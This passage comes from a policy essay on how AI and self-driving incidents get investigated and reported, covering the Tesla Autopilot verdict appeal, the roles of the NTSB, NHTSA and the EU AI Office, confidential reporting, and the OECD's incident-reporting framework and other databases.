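The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the case as pending, with the latest entry dated 9 July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court that day to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court based that limit on Tesla's share of the compensation,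 the punitive damages would fall to $127.8 million and the total to $170.4 million.

### Three kinds of investigator

The records also have to reach somebody who can make sense of them and has no reason to distort the result:

| Investigator | Access | Power afterwards | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accident board, such as the NTSB | Can demand documents and testimony | Recommendations only | Slow, and companies can ignore it |
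| Regulator, such as NHTSA or the EU's AI Office | Can demand documents and answers | Recalls, restrictions or fines | People speak to it through lawyers |
| Reviewers the company invites | What the company agrees to show | None, apart from publicity | The company sets the scope |

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of accidents and doesn't decide who was at fault. By law, nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The board published its findings twenty months later. It found that the safety driver was inattentive, that the software hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing, and that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. A prosecutor interested only in the driver might not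 have needed the findings about the software and braking.

The US National Transportation Safety Board lets companies take part in its investigations because they understand their machines, but it doesn't let them run the inquiry. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation for publishing details of a crash without permission.

The AI Office has stronger powers on paper. For the systems it supervises, it can inspect premises and order a company to explain a system or keep data. It can also demand daily payments of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies. An order to keep data is most useful on the first day, when automatic deletion is still running, so the office should send it before deciding whether anyone broke the law.

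The NTSB investigates only transport accidents, and no equivalent board investigates incidents involving software agents. A board with the power to demand records could have asked OpenAI why its on-call staff let the hacking test continue on 27 June, a question that the review by METR and Redwood Research didn't cover.

### Does blame make people hide things?

The argument for protecting people who report incidents is that shielding them from blame prevents more harm than punishing them does. The people who know most about an incident are often those who made a mistake. If they can lose their jobs or end up in court for what they say, they will say less, and investigators will miss causes that could hurt someone else.

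Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own errors to a confidential system that NASA runs. If they report an unintentional error within ten days, the aviation regulator normally imposes no penalty. The system has collected well over a million reports, many of which nobody else could have supplied. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

But secrecy also protects companies from customers, competitors and legal claims. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public-records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Because so few companies build frontier models, insiders will probably guess which company a summary describes, but an injured person won't be able to prove it. A company that knows its report will stay confidential also has less reason to correct the problem quickly.

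Fear of blame mostly silences employees, whereas a company has a legal duty to report and can be fined for staying silent. An authority can therefore promise an on-call engineer that it won't use her statement against her and still punish the company for ignoring an alert. It can also treat kinds of evidence differently. Protecting frank interviews makes sense because they depend on somebody agreeing to give them, but logs exist regardless, and the injured person should be able to get them.

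This works less well in a small start-up, where the engineer who made the mistake may also own a third of the company. The promise also should not cover anyone who deletes the log.

### Shared databases

A single company sees only its own incidents. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework so that AI incidents can be described in the same way everywhere. Its 29 items, most of them optional, include the kind of harm, who suffered it, and what the system was supposed to do. The draft guidance on Article 73 (European Commission, 2025) seeks to align with the OECD's work "wherever possible", so one description might eventually serve several authorities.

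The framework sets no deadlines and cannot require anyone to report. It helps people compare incidents but not reconstruct them, since a field for "type of harm" won't show whether a robot reversed before or after a telephone call. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend on news reports, so they are likely to miss an agent that deletes a small firm's files.

Official crash data has gaps too. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that companies don't have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, and that one crash may appear in several reports. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the crash description, which is often the most useful part of a report.

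Differences in whether cars report crashes automatically also distort the figures. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 serious crashes with driver assistance switched on. One gets an automatic message from nearly every car and reports 90 crashes, while the other relies on customers' complaints and reports 30. The first looks three times as dangerous because it learns of more of its crashes.

Databases are more useful for finding similar cases. A developer whose robot has reversed over someone's foot could search for others that moved after a collision, and would find the Cruise case. It would help if each entry also stated who holds the log and when they may delete it, so that an injured person could request it before then.
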